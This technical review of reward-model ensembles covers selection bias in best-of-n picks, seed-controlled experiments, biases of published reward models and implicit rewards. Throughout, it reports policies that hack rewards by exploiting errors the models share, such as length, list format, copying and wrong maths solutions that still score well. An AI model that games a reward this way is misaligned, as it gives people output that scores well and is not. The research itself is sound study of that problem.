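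A reward model that disagrees with the others is not necessarily wrong. Luo and colleagues gave ten reward models five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, selected the response pairs on which any two models disagreed most, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to choose the better response. Its choice matched the preference of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B in 91.6% of that model's disagreements, but matched that of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in only 24.9%. A high score from the first model alone is therefore more credible than one from the second alone, at least for ordinary responses rather than the adversarial texts that Adv-RM finds.

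### The selection effect

A text chosen because one reward model scored it highly will usually score lower with the others, even if none of the models has a quirk. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes the observed performance of a selected winner as biased upwards. The winner's score probably reflects both merit and luck, and the luck does not carry over to a new measurement.

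Suppose that a member's z-score for a text is the sum of a part common to all members and a random error of its own, both normally distributed. If the z-scores of two members have correlation ρ, then a text with score z from the first gets, on average,

ρ · z

from the second. The best of 1,000 texts has an expected z-score of about 3.2 with the member that chose it. At ρ = 0.6, the other members would give it about 1.9. A larger search makes the drop bigger: the best of 100,000 texts would have about 4.4 with the member that chose it and 2.6 with the others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same kind of result for proposed improvements to an AI system, where the best-measured proposal overstates its true gain by more when less of the measured variation is real. The lowest-scoring texts rise in the same way.

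Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model picked the best of n responses, it scored its picks higher than other reward models trained on the same data did.

A text selected for its high score from one member should therefore be judged by the other members' scores. If those are also high, they are evidence of a shared preference, while the selecting member's own score adds almost nothing. How far the others' average falls below that score also matters. In the example with ρ = 0.6, luck would produce an average of 1.9 from the other members, while an average of 0.1 suggests a quirk. The ordinary responses from step 1 can be used to estimate ρ, although the relation between two members may be different at the extremes.

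A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so "luck" here means an error specific to one text. A quirk should also show up in similar texts. If a member seems to overrate answers that end with a proverb, a researcher can write new answers with and without a closing proverb and have all members score them. Nobody chose the new answers for their scores, so if that member still rewards the closing proverb more than the others do, the selection effect can't explain it.

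An ensemble can also choose texts jointly, for instance by their average score. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) study the equivalent problem of evaluating the chosen winner when one judge scores each candidate several times with random noise. With three scores per candidate, their method chooses a winner using two, evaluates it using the third, then rotates the roles and averages the results. They prove that some score must always be held back, because no formula applied to a fixed table of scores gives an unbiased estimate for a rule that selects using as many scores per candidate as the table holds. By analogy, an ensemble of five could choose with four members and judge with the fifth.

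Holding a member back works fully only if its errors are independent of the choosers' errors. Shah and Li also work out what happens when each pair of errors has correlation ρ. If J scores do the choosing, the fraction of the winner's excess that reappears in the held-back score is

Jρ / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With four models choosing the texts and ρ = 0.5, this is 80%. A fifth model would repeat most of any overestimate by the other four, because it shares much of their error.

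### An example with four members

The following numbers are invented. Members A1 and A2 share base model A, and members B1 and B2 share base model B. The members of each pair differ only in their fine-tuning seed. A search on A1 returned four answers. T1 is short and correct, T2 is formatted as a list, T3 ends with a proverb, and T4 is padded with repetition.

Each z-score splits into three parts:

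score = overall mean ± base effect + seed residual.

The overall mean is the average score of all four members. The base effect is half the difference between the A members' average and the B members' average, added for A members and subtracted for B members. The seed residual is a member's score minus the average for its base. For T2, the A members average 2.3 and the B members −0.05, so the overall mean is 1.125 and the base effect is 1.175. A1 scores 0.2 above the average for its base, so the three parts add up to its score: 1.125 + 1.175 + 0.2 = 2.5.

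| Text | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Overall mean | Base effect | Residual of A1 (A2 is the opposite) | Residual of B1 (B2 is the opposite) | Mean without A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, short and correct | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.250 | 0.050 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 2.20 |
| T2, list | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.125 | 1.175 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| T3, proverb | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.775 | 0.625 | 1.20 | −0.15 | 0.17 |
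| T4, padded | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.250 | 0.050 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 2.20 |

Ranking the texts by A1's score would put T3 first, although the other members give it unremarkable scores. The overall mean accounts for nearly all of T1's score. For T2, the base effect is large and the residuals are small, so the preference for lists is associated with base A.

T3's largest part is A1's residual, as expected of a quirk. The table also shows a base effect of 0.625, but this is an artefact because A1's high score raises the average for base A, and part of that rise is counted as a base effect. A2 has the same base but gives T3 only 0.2, about the same as the B members' average of 0.15. Leaving out A1, which the selection effect requires anyway, removes almost all of the base effect. For T2, the gap between the bases remains without A1, with a score of 2.1 from A2 and an average of −0.05 from the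 B members.

Two members per base are very few. If A2 had happened to acquire the same quirk as A1, T3 would look just like T2. A real comparison would need more seeds for each base and several texts with each feature.

T1 and T4 have the same scores, and therefore the same derived numbers, so nothing in the table distinguishes them. The people whose judgments the members were supposed to learn would want T1 to score highly but would reject the padding in T4. Adding more members that also reward padding would not reveal the difference.

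### Ten published reward models

Christian and colleagues took ten models from the RewardBench leaderboard of January 2025: nine from the top 20 and the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. The models came from five developers. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. The exhaustive search with the "greatest thing ever" question already amounts to cross-scoring for the tokens that the vocabularies share, because every model scored each of them. The last two columns below come from the restricted lists and leave out slurs and other offensive words.

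| Reward model | Base model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Highest token | Among the 20 lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma | Gemma 2, 27B | 1.9 | 0.4 | LOVE | Verbs of attack, "airlines", "Offices" |
| Skywork-Gemma v0.2 | Gemma 2, 27B | −9.3 | 1.0 | LOVE | Words for abuse and sexual crime |
| Skywork-Gemma | Gemma 2, 27B | −30.4 | 3.5 | Love | Words for abuse, "wildfires", "pesticides" |
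| Skywork-Llama v0.2 | Llama 3.1, 8B | −18.7 | 2.4 | LIFE | "Syria", "Venezuela", "cigarettes" |
| QRM-Llama | Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.6 | 3.1 | LOVE | Persian and Arabic words, including "oil" and "Iraq" |
| URM-Llama | Llama 3.1, 8B | −0.1 | 0.2 | Love | Swear words, "epilepsy" |
| GRM-Llama 8B | Llama 3, 8B | −14.2 | 0.9 | LOVE | Words for violent crime |
| GRM-Llama 3B | Llama 3.2, 3B | −6.8 | 1.6 | freedom | Pieces of code, words for violence, "coronavirus" |
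| ArmoRM | Llama 3, 8B | 0.0 | Below 0.04 | LOVE | Words for terrorism, "Democrats", "Republicans" |
| GRM-Gemma 2B | Gemma 2, 2B | −5.3 | 1.4 | LOVE | Words for violent crime, "neoliberal" |

A variant of "love" is among the four highest-scoring tokens for all ten models, which is the one clear shared preference at the top. Words for harm are common at the bottom, but each list also has odd tokens that are hard to connect with any rater's judgment. Answers that avoid the question, such as "disputed", "subjective" and "opinion", are among the top 20 for four of the six Llama-based models and for none of the four Gemma-based ones. That resembles the pattern of T2, but with so few models it could be chance.

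Christian and colleagues look most closely at GRM-Gemma 2B and GRM-Llama 3B, which come from the same developer. Near the top of its ranking, the Gemma-based model has "love" and other words for feelings, such as "wonder" and "hope", while the Llama-based model has "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery". At the bottom, the Gemma-based model has slurs, swear words and words for violence, while the Llama-based model has mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness had a stronger effect on the Gemma-based model and training for helpfulness on the Llama-based one.

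The contrast between the lowest-scoring tokens is weaker than it looks, because it partly reflects the models' vocabularies. Code fragments make up 18 of the 22 lowest tokens the study prints for GRM-Llama 3B. On the restricted list, they make up fewer than half of the lowest 20, and most of the rest are words for violence, illness or groups of people. Ranking code fragments lowest is also not typical of Llama-based models. GRM-Llama 8B, by the same developer, has words for crime at the bottom even on its full list.

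To see what makes two models similar, Christian and colleagues computed τ for every pair of models and regressed it on four factors: whether the two shared a base model, whether they shared a developer, and how close they were in size and in leaderboard rank. Each factor predicted similarity on its own. With all four in the regression, only leaderboard rank was clearly significant (p < 0.0001), while sharing a base model was marginally significant (p < 0.10). The best-fitting regression kept only those two factors, with coefficients of 0.69 for rank and 0.05 for base model, and explained 80% of the variation.

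Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models inherit some biases from their base models, but their regression is weak evidence for this. In their sample, rank nearly coincides with the base model's version and size: ranks 2, 3 and 5 are all built on Gemma 2 27B, ranks 10 to 12 on Llama 3.1 8B, and ranks 17, 19 and 20 on other Llama 3 versions. A regression can't reliably separate factors that vary together, so some of the effect attributed to rank may be due to the base model. The 45 pairs are also not independent, since each model appears in nine of them, which can make the p-values too small.

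### The ten models against human rankings

The study also compared the models with people, using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items (things, people or concepts) and choose which they rank higher. The data covered about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users. Each model scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

The average τ was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking (range 0.22 to 0.39). This means that two models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, while a model and the human ranking agreed on about 65%. The models therefore shared something that the human ranking lacked. Limits of the human data explain some of the difference. Visitors saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, they were probably not a representative group, and some items had only six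 comparisons, which makes their human ranks unreliable.

Agreement with people was weaker at the bottom. Among the 100 items that people ranked highest, τ was 0.19, and among the 100 they ranked lowest it was 0.08, which is close to no relation. Both figures are below 0.29 partly because items within a narrow range are harder to order. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most models placed it considerably higher. Token scores were similarly asymmetric. In eight of the ten models, they varied more steeply with how positive a word was among positive words than among negative ones. Christian and colleagues think this asymmetry may come from asking raters which response is better and never which is worse. Whatever the cause, low-scoring texts are a less reliable guide to human judgment than high-scoring ones.

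Some of the largest gaps look like shared preferences that the raters never intended. People ranked "universe" first, but its average rank across the models was 320. "Human sexual activity" fell from 45th to 5,913th, and "Black people" from about 203rd to 6,591st. In the token search, words for gay people and for Black people were also among the lowest-scoring tokens. When Christian and colleagues added up the scores for "best thing" and "worst thing", names of ethnic, religious and sexual groups had some of the lowest totals for models on both base families. These models penalise mentioning the groups at all, even as the worst thing, so the low scores on the "greatest thing" question probably don't just mean that the words are strange answers.

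Christian and colleagues say this preference probably comes from preference data in which such words appear mostly in harmful responses that raters rejected. If so, the raters were objecting to the abuse, but the models learned to give the names low scores. Cross-scoring alone would group this preference with the one for "love", so the human ranking is needed to tell them apart.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "greatest thing" question, this held in eight of the ten models, and in five after allowing for how positive the words were. Raters had no obvious reason to teach this preference, and Christian and colleagues suspect that it came from pretraining, in which a model learns how often each word occurs.

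The study shows how much reward models with similar benchmark scores can differ, but not why. The ten models differ in base model, size, preference data and training method as well as in seed, and their developers documented the data poorly. GRM-Llama 8B ranked "sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. Either result could have come from an unlucky seed or from something in the data that a second training run would reproduce. Christian and colleagues isolated the effect of the base model in a controlled test published in 2026.

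## Ensembles that differ only in their random seeds

Training several reward models with the same data and settings but different random seeds rules out most of the explanations that the ten published models left open. Most such experiments vary only the fine-tuning seed, but pretraining also uses a random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues varied both in a paper published in December 2023 and revised in 2024.

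### Two seeds for every reward model

They pretrained T5 from scratch 15 times, using five seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). T5 learns by filling in missing stretches of web text. They then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times for each of three tasks, which produced 25 reward models per task and size, or 225 in all.

Two of the tasks use human preference data. TL;DR is to summarize a Reddit post, and Helpfulness is to write an assistant's next reply in a conversation. The third task, XSum/NLI, is to summarize a news article faithfully. Its reward models were trained on single examples labelled by whether one text follows from another, not on preference pairs.

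The same 25 reward models can be grouped into either finetune ensembles or pretrain ensembles. Architecture, preference data and settings are the same in both, so if the members of a pretrain ensemble agree less than those of a finetune ensemble, the pretraining seed is the reason.

### Similar accuracy, different picks

Reward models that differed only in their seeds had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, so a developer would have had little reason to choose one over another on that basis. Across the 25 models for each task and size, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. For example, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

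Eisenstein and colleagues found differences between the reward models when each one chose the best of n responses and the others scored its choice. With the largest models on TL;DR, an average summary scored 0.67. The best of 64 received 2.88 from the model that picked it, 2.63 from models that shared its pretraining seed, and 2.35 from models with other pretraining seeds.

The selection effect explains why both groups of judges gave lower scores than the picker, but it explains the difference between the two groups only if the models that shared a pretraining seed also shared some of the picker's errors.

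Dividing the gain in the judges' scores by the gain in the picker's score makes the results easier to compare. With the same pretraining seed, the judges' gain in this example was (2.63 − 0.67) / (2.88 − 0.67), or 89%, of the picker's. The table gives this share for the largest n tested (64 for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness) and how often two models picked the same response out of 16.

| Task and model size | Gain confirmed, same pretraining seed | Gain confirmed, different pretraining seed | Same pick of 16, same pretraining seed | Same pick of 16, different pretraining seed |
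|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 94% | 80% | 70% | 45% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 92% | 74% | 65% | 39% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 89% | 76% | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 92% | 78% | 62% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 90% | 79% | 58% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 89% | 81% | 55% | 44% |

Two models from different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time in every row. Models picking at random would agree only 6% of the time, so these models still had a lot in common. Some of the disagreements must be harmless, because a tiny change in score can reverse the order of two nearly equal responses.

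Larger models did not close the gap between the two groups of judges. On TL;DR, the gap was 15 percentage points for the smallest models and 13 for the largest, and it was widest at the middle size. On Helpfulness, it shrank from 14 points for the smallest models to 8 for the largest, which have 3 billion parameters. The fine-tuning seed seems to matter more as models grow, since models that shared a pretraining seed picked the same response less often at each larger size. This trend is only suggestive because it rests on three sizes and two tasks.

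While training policies on TL;DR with reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was small, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. Agreement on ordinary responses therefore poorly predicts agreement on the texts that an optimised policy writes.

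### What a finetune ensemble misses

Suppose one pretraining run happens to leave a network with a strong link between exclamation marks and friendliness. All five members of a finetune ensemble start from that network. Fine-tuning gives each one a new scoring head and a new order of examples, but neither removes the link unless the preference pairs contradict it. All five members may then overrate answers full of exclamation marks. Cross-scoring would class this as a shared preference, and a researcher who assumed that shared preferences come from the data would attribute it to the raters.

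The one-in-100,000 probability that five members share an accident no longer applies to a finetune ensemble, because its members all start from the same pretrained model. If an accident has a 0.1 chance of happening in pretraining and fine-tuning preserves it, the probability that all five members have it is 0.1. Adding more members provides more samples of what fine-tuning can do, but still only one of what pretraining can do.

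In the invented example with members A1, A2, B1 and B2, the two A members rewarded lists and the two B members did not. A finetune ensemble contains only A members, so in its scores the preference for lists would look just like the preference for short, correct answers.

In the T5 experiments, judges that shared the picker's pretraining seed missed much of its overestimate. For the smallest models on TL;DR, judges from other pretraining seeds scored the picks 0.28 points lower than the picker did. Judges with the picker's own pretraining seed scored them only 0.08 points lower, so they detected about 27% of the overestimate that the other judges found. That share was 47% for the largest models. On Helpfulness, it rose from 36% for the smallest models to 59% for the largest. The true overestimates could be larger, because an error that all 25 reward models made would not show up with either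 group of judges.

The same problem affects attempts to measure reward hacking with a second reward model. An earlier study trained a policy on one reward model and checked it with another, but both came from base models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues think this may have made the hacking look milder than it was.

### Better policies, with less hacking

If pretrain ensembles have more varied errors, combining their members' scores should cancel more of them. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to choose and train policies. They evaluated the results with T5-XXL, a larger reward model fine-tuned on the same preference data. The win rate is the share of prompts for which T5-XXL scored the new response higher than one from the starting policy.

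With the 3-billion-parameter models and best-of-64 on TL;DR, single reward models had an average win rate of 85.3%. Averaging scores across a finetune ensemble raised it to 87.3%, and across a pretrain ensemble to 90.0%. With best-of-32 on Helpfulness, the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%, respectively. More cautious ways of combining scores, such as subtracting the standard deviation or taking the minimum, generally did no better than the plain average.

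The difference was clearer in reinforcement learning, where policies moved further from their starting point. The next table shows the judge's average score on TL;DR for policies trained with 770-million-parameter reward models. A lower λ means a weaker KL penalty.

| Reward used in training | Judge's score at λ = 0.03 | Judge's score at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.51 | 1.43 |
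| Average of a finetune ensemble | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Average of a pretrain ensemble | 1.85 | 2.04 |

Extra optimisation made the policies worse with a single reward model or a finetune ensemble, but better with a pretrain ensemble. But with the smallest reward models, the same change in λ lowered the score of the pretrain ensemble's policy from −0.34 to −0.82.

T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to evaluate, so it could have learned some of the same errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data, and prompted it to choose the better of two responses. They gave it each pair in both orders, sampled eight answers per order and took the majority answer. Because this was expensive, they used it only for the largest reward models.

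PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single reward models. But its ratings showed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's did, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge fine-tuned on the same preference data as the reward models can overestimate how well a policy does. So someone comparing extreme texts can't treat a bigger reward model trained on the same pairs as an independent check. PaLM 2's ratings also gave weaker support for pretrain ensembles in one setting, best-of-32 on Helpfulness, where pretrain and finetune ensembles did not differ significantly.

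### Errors that different pretraining seeds had in common

On XSum/NLI, ensembles helped only a little, and the two kinds did about equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models favoured the same simple strategy of keeping summaries short, in which case combining them would not help.

They looked for such strategies by reading the policies' outputs. Using 770-million-parameter reward models, they trained policies on the individual members of a pretrain ensemble and another on the members' average. They found five changes that took the outputs far outside the range of the training data.

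| Task | Feature | In the preference data | After policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Answers in list format | About 8% of both chosen and rejected responses | About 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble |
| TL;DR | Length | Chosen summaries slightly longer | Doubled for the ensemble, and much longer for its members |
| TL;DR | Longest passage copied from the post | Slightly longer in chosen summaries | Doubled for the ensemble |
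| XSum/NLI | Length | No preference pairs | Fell rapidly for all members |
| XSum/NLI | Use of numbers | No preference pairs | Fell rapidly for all members |

These errors probably have different origins. The TL;DR raters chose slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, so the reward models learned a real tendency and the policies exaggerated it. In XSum/NLI, a short summary without numbers contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Rewarding it is consistent with what the models learned about factual support, but people also want summaries to be informative.

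The preference for lists is harder to explain. Lists were equally common among chosen and rejected responses, so the data contain no obvious preference for them. The preference can't be an accident of one pretraining run either, because policies trained on members from three different runs all drifted towards lists. The members still shared an architecture and a source of pretraining text. Lists may also correlate with something raters liked, such as thoroughness. And all the Helpfulness policies started from the same version of PaLM 2, for which lists may have been an easy way to raise the score.

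This is a direct problem for the premise that preferences shared by independently trained members come from the objective they learned from the data. However, the members did not fully agree on lists. Policies trained on the other two members did not reach 50%, so the list results fit the paper's summary that "all members agree" less well than the length changes do.

Changes in a policy's writing are indirect evidence about reward scores, but Eisenstein and colleagues also give an example of cross-scoring. One Helpfulness policy wrote a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user, and every reward model shown scored it above average despite its low true quality.

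They attribute this to how the models extrapolate. Ensemble members tend to disagree usefully about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but ensembles understate uncertainty far from the training data. Policy training pushes responses away from that boundary and into regions where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

A toy calculation shows why disagreement may give little protection outside the range of the training data. Suppose that summaries in the training data have a maximum length, and that each unit of length beyond it adds 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points to the scores of five ensemble members. At d units past the maximum, the average bonus is d points and the standard deviation is about 0.14d. Subtracting the standard deviation leaves about 0.86d, so longer summaries still score higher, however long they get.

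Subtracting a multiple of the variance, as one of Coste and colleagues' rules does, eventually reverses the trend. The variance is 0.02d², so with a weight of 0.5 the combined bonus is

d − 0.01d²,

which peaks at d = 50. If readers lose patience after two extra units, the penalty takes effect much too late. The members disagree about how much to reward length, but they all reward it, and the policy needs nothing more than that.

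### Two earlier studies with one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already suspected that a shared pretrained model makes ensembles too uniform. They wanted to use disagreement between ensemble members to decide which pairs of summaries people should label next. Their main base model was a 417-million-parameter model related to DeepMind's Gopher. Each ensemble member started with the same pretrained weights and a new random final layer, and they then fine-tuned the whole network. To add variety, they also gave each member a random half of the data, with double weight.

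Labeling the pairs on which the ensemble's members disagreed most did not produce significantly more accurate reward models than labeling randomly chosen pairs. The method picked the pair with the most disagreement from each random batch of 16 until it had 4,096 labels.

To see why, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on the full dataset, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels sampled from it. Because they then knew the right answers exactly, they could compare each ensemble's disagreement about a pair with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and rose to 0.36 with 42. They calculated that even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Giving the members different samples of the data made no significant difference.

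The ensemble's average predictions were nonetheless well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a summary an 80% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 80% of the time. The averages therefore gave a roughly accurate overall error rate, but disagreement among the members was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. This fits the later Adv-RM result that, among ordinary responses like these summaries, disagreement between two reward models had almost no relation to quality.

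Gleave and Irving blamed the shared pretrained model and proposed pretraining several models, but they did not test the idea. The T5 experiment partly tested it and showed that different pretraining seeds make reward models more diverse, but it didn't measure whether their disagreement predicts error any better.

Coste and colleagues were much more optimistic in October 2023, although they too used a single pretrained model per ensemble. They built their ensembles of five from the openly available Pythia language models and labeled the preference data with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

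With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance across the ensemble removed any sign of overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods needed only a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

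Several differences in design could explain why the two groups reached such different conclusions:

- **Labels.** In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model both labelled the data and judged the policies. If it had a taste for long answers, the reward models would learn that taste and the judge would approve of the results. A bias that human raters would recognise as an error can't show up as one in this setup. Random label flips don't restore it, because they make the data noisier without favouring any particular kind of text.
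- **Optimisation.** Coste and colleagues trained policies for 3,000 steps and tracked quality along the way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy almost to convergence for each KL weight, usually for 20,000 steps. They point out that a policy caught partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at that distance from the start.
- **What counted as failure.** Coste and colleagues looked mainly for a falling gold score. Eisenstein and colleagues also read the outputs and looked for specific habits.

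The optimistic results also hint at shared errors. Without a KL penalty, taking the lowest score reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. That rule fails only when every member overestimates a response, so all five probably overestimated the same responses.

### Ten scoring heads on one frozen network

The scattered scores for the Superman answer came from an ensemble whose members had very little room to differ, though they look like strong evidence that seeds matter. Two papers describe this ensemble, the 2025 paper by Banerjee and colleagues and *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024), which they have since revised. Both papers give the same base model, 50,000 preference pairs, training steps and number of trainable parameters, so they report one experiment and count as one piece of evidence.

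Its ten members share one network, and each has its own scoring head. The researchers first fine-tuned a single reward model built on Gemma-2B, stopping early. They then attached nine more scoring heads, froze the rest of the network and trained only the heads. Each head is a list of 2,048 weights, so the ten have 20,480 trainable parameters in total, compared with about two billion in the network. Because the rest of the network was frozen, this stage took only 7 hours, while training the original model took 51.

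The heads all take the same 2,048 numbers as input, which the frozen network computes from the prompt and response. If those numbers are nearly the same for a good answer and a bad one, no head can score the two very differently. All ten members share whatever the base model learned in pretraining and in the first round of fine-tuning. They were also trained on the examples in the same order, because they were trained in parallel in a single run.

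The revised paper reports how much the ten scores, on a scale from 1 to 20, varied on four parts of the benchmark RewardBench. It also reports the variance of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. Taking the difference removes any constant that a head adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt. The last column below is a rough estimate of how much of the score variance is specific to the individual response. It assumes that the two responses' scores vary equally, so each contributes half the variance of the difference.

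| Part of RewardBench | Mean variance of the chosen response's score | Mean variance of the difference | Share specific to the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 28% |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 8% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 14% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 1% |

A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of two points, but most of this disagreement has no effect on which response wins. Banerjee and colleagues (2025) rightly say that constants alone cannot explain the variation, since the differences vary too. On Reasoning, however, the heads gave almost identical preferences.

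The training method would produce this pattern, because adding a constant to the scores of all the responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss. A head's weights on features that depend only on the prompt therefore don't affect the loss, so they stay close to their random starting values.

Even the remaining disagreement is weak evidence of how many different preferences could fit the data. Fitting one linear head on a frozen network is logistic regression, which with this many pairs normally has a single best solution for the features that differ between responses. Ten heads trained long enough would therefore end up with nearly the same preferences. These heads trained for only half a pass through the data, so part of their disagreement may come from unfinished training.

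Giving the members more parameters of their own seems to help against reward hacking. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work that found ensembles with separate LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added inside a network, more effective than ensembles with separate linear heads.

Disagreement between heads can still be useful for training policies. In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues put 20 heads on a small Llama model and fine-tuned the whole network along with them. Their method subtracts a baseline from each reward and divides the result by the variance across heads, so rewards on which the heads disagree count for less. They measured how often a trained policy ended up worse than its starting point, as scored by a gold model. With ordinary training, this happened to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy in 28% to 64% of cases, depending on how far the policy could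 move. With their method, it happened in only 5% to 7%. Subtracting a multiple of the variance, as Coste and colleagues had proposed, gave 27% to 62%.

The benefit was more modest for a smaller Pythia policy, whose risk at the largest distance fell from 38% to 25%. The gold model and the preference data also come from the same project, AlpacaFarm, so the gold model could also have failed to detect an error in the data. These results show that variation between heads can indicate where a policy should be cautious, but not that the heads would reveal an error in the network they share.

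### No repeat on current models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models with both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, published in August 2026, still relies on Eisenstein and colleagues for the finding that diversity introduced before fine-tuning helps more than diversity from fine-tuning alone. Cost is an obvious obstacle, since repeating the experiment would take several complete pretraining runs of a model that developers normally pretrain once. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models, so others can at least extend the experiment to new preference data.

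The size of the pretraining effect in today's reward models is unknown. The largest T5 reward model tested had 3 billion parameters, and the Helpfulness results suggest that the effect may shrink as models grow. Current base models also learn from far more text, which could make separate pretraining runs more alike. Larger models and more text would not necessarily remove errors that all the runs share.

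Recent evidence that such errors persist comes from a different kind of ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models assigned to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. The four came from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the Qwen model was also the one being trained. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising. Even using evaluators from four families did not stop the model from finding wrong solutions that scored well.

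## Ensembles built on different base models

In the T5 experiment, the pretraining runs differed only in their seed. Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture, pretraining text and the later tuning by Meta and Google, so reward models built on them differ more from the start. Christian and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that difference remains after both have been trained on human preferences.

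### Ten public models and a list of words

They tested the ten RewardBench models from their 2025 token search again, using word lists that psychologists had compiled. The main list, the Big Two, has words for agency, the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and for communion, relationships with others ("love", "friends", "relationships"). The researchers recorded where each model ranked these words in answer to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with slight variations in wording such as "the greatest thing ever" and "the most good thing in the world".

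A fixed list reduces the selection effect because its words were not chosen for scoring highly with one of the models. Some of the effect may remain, since the earlier contrast between "love" and "freedom" probably suggested the theme.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when it asked for the worst thing, so they depended on the question as well as the words. The effect was moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. Two normal distributions that far apart still overlap by more than 80%.

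The difference is larger at the top of the rankings, which matters most for what a trained policy writes. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, such as "Freedom" and "Opportunity".

A second dictionary covers five moral themes. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may only reflect how highly the models score such words regardless of the prompt.

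Like the token search, the survey can't show that the base model caused any of this, because the ten models also differ in size, data and training method.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they were built on should have it too. Christian and colleagues took the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and ranked 82 nouns from the Big Two list by the probability each model gave them as an answer. The same pattern appeared, including the reversal on negative prompts. It also appeared in the pretrained versions, so the difference existed before Google and Meta tuned the models.

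The researchers then looked for differences without a word list, by treating the gap between two language models as a reward. In the RLHF solution given earlier, training multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + C(x),

where π₁ is the model before training, π₂ is the model after it, and C(x) is again a constant that depends only on the prompt. The formula works for almost any two language models, even if nobody trained one from the other. It gives the reward that would turn the first into the second, called the implicit reward. An exhaustive token search can then find its extreme texts as it would for an ordinary reward model.

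Used directly, the log-ratio puts junk at the extremes. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ has a log-ratio of 9.2, although neither model would ever write it. A token that rises from 0.01 to 0.5 has a log-ratio of only 3.9. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

score = ½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p and q are its probabilities under the first and second model. The junk token now scores about 0.00000005 and the other about 1.

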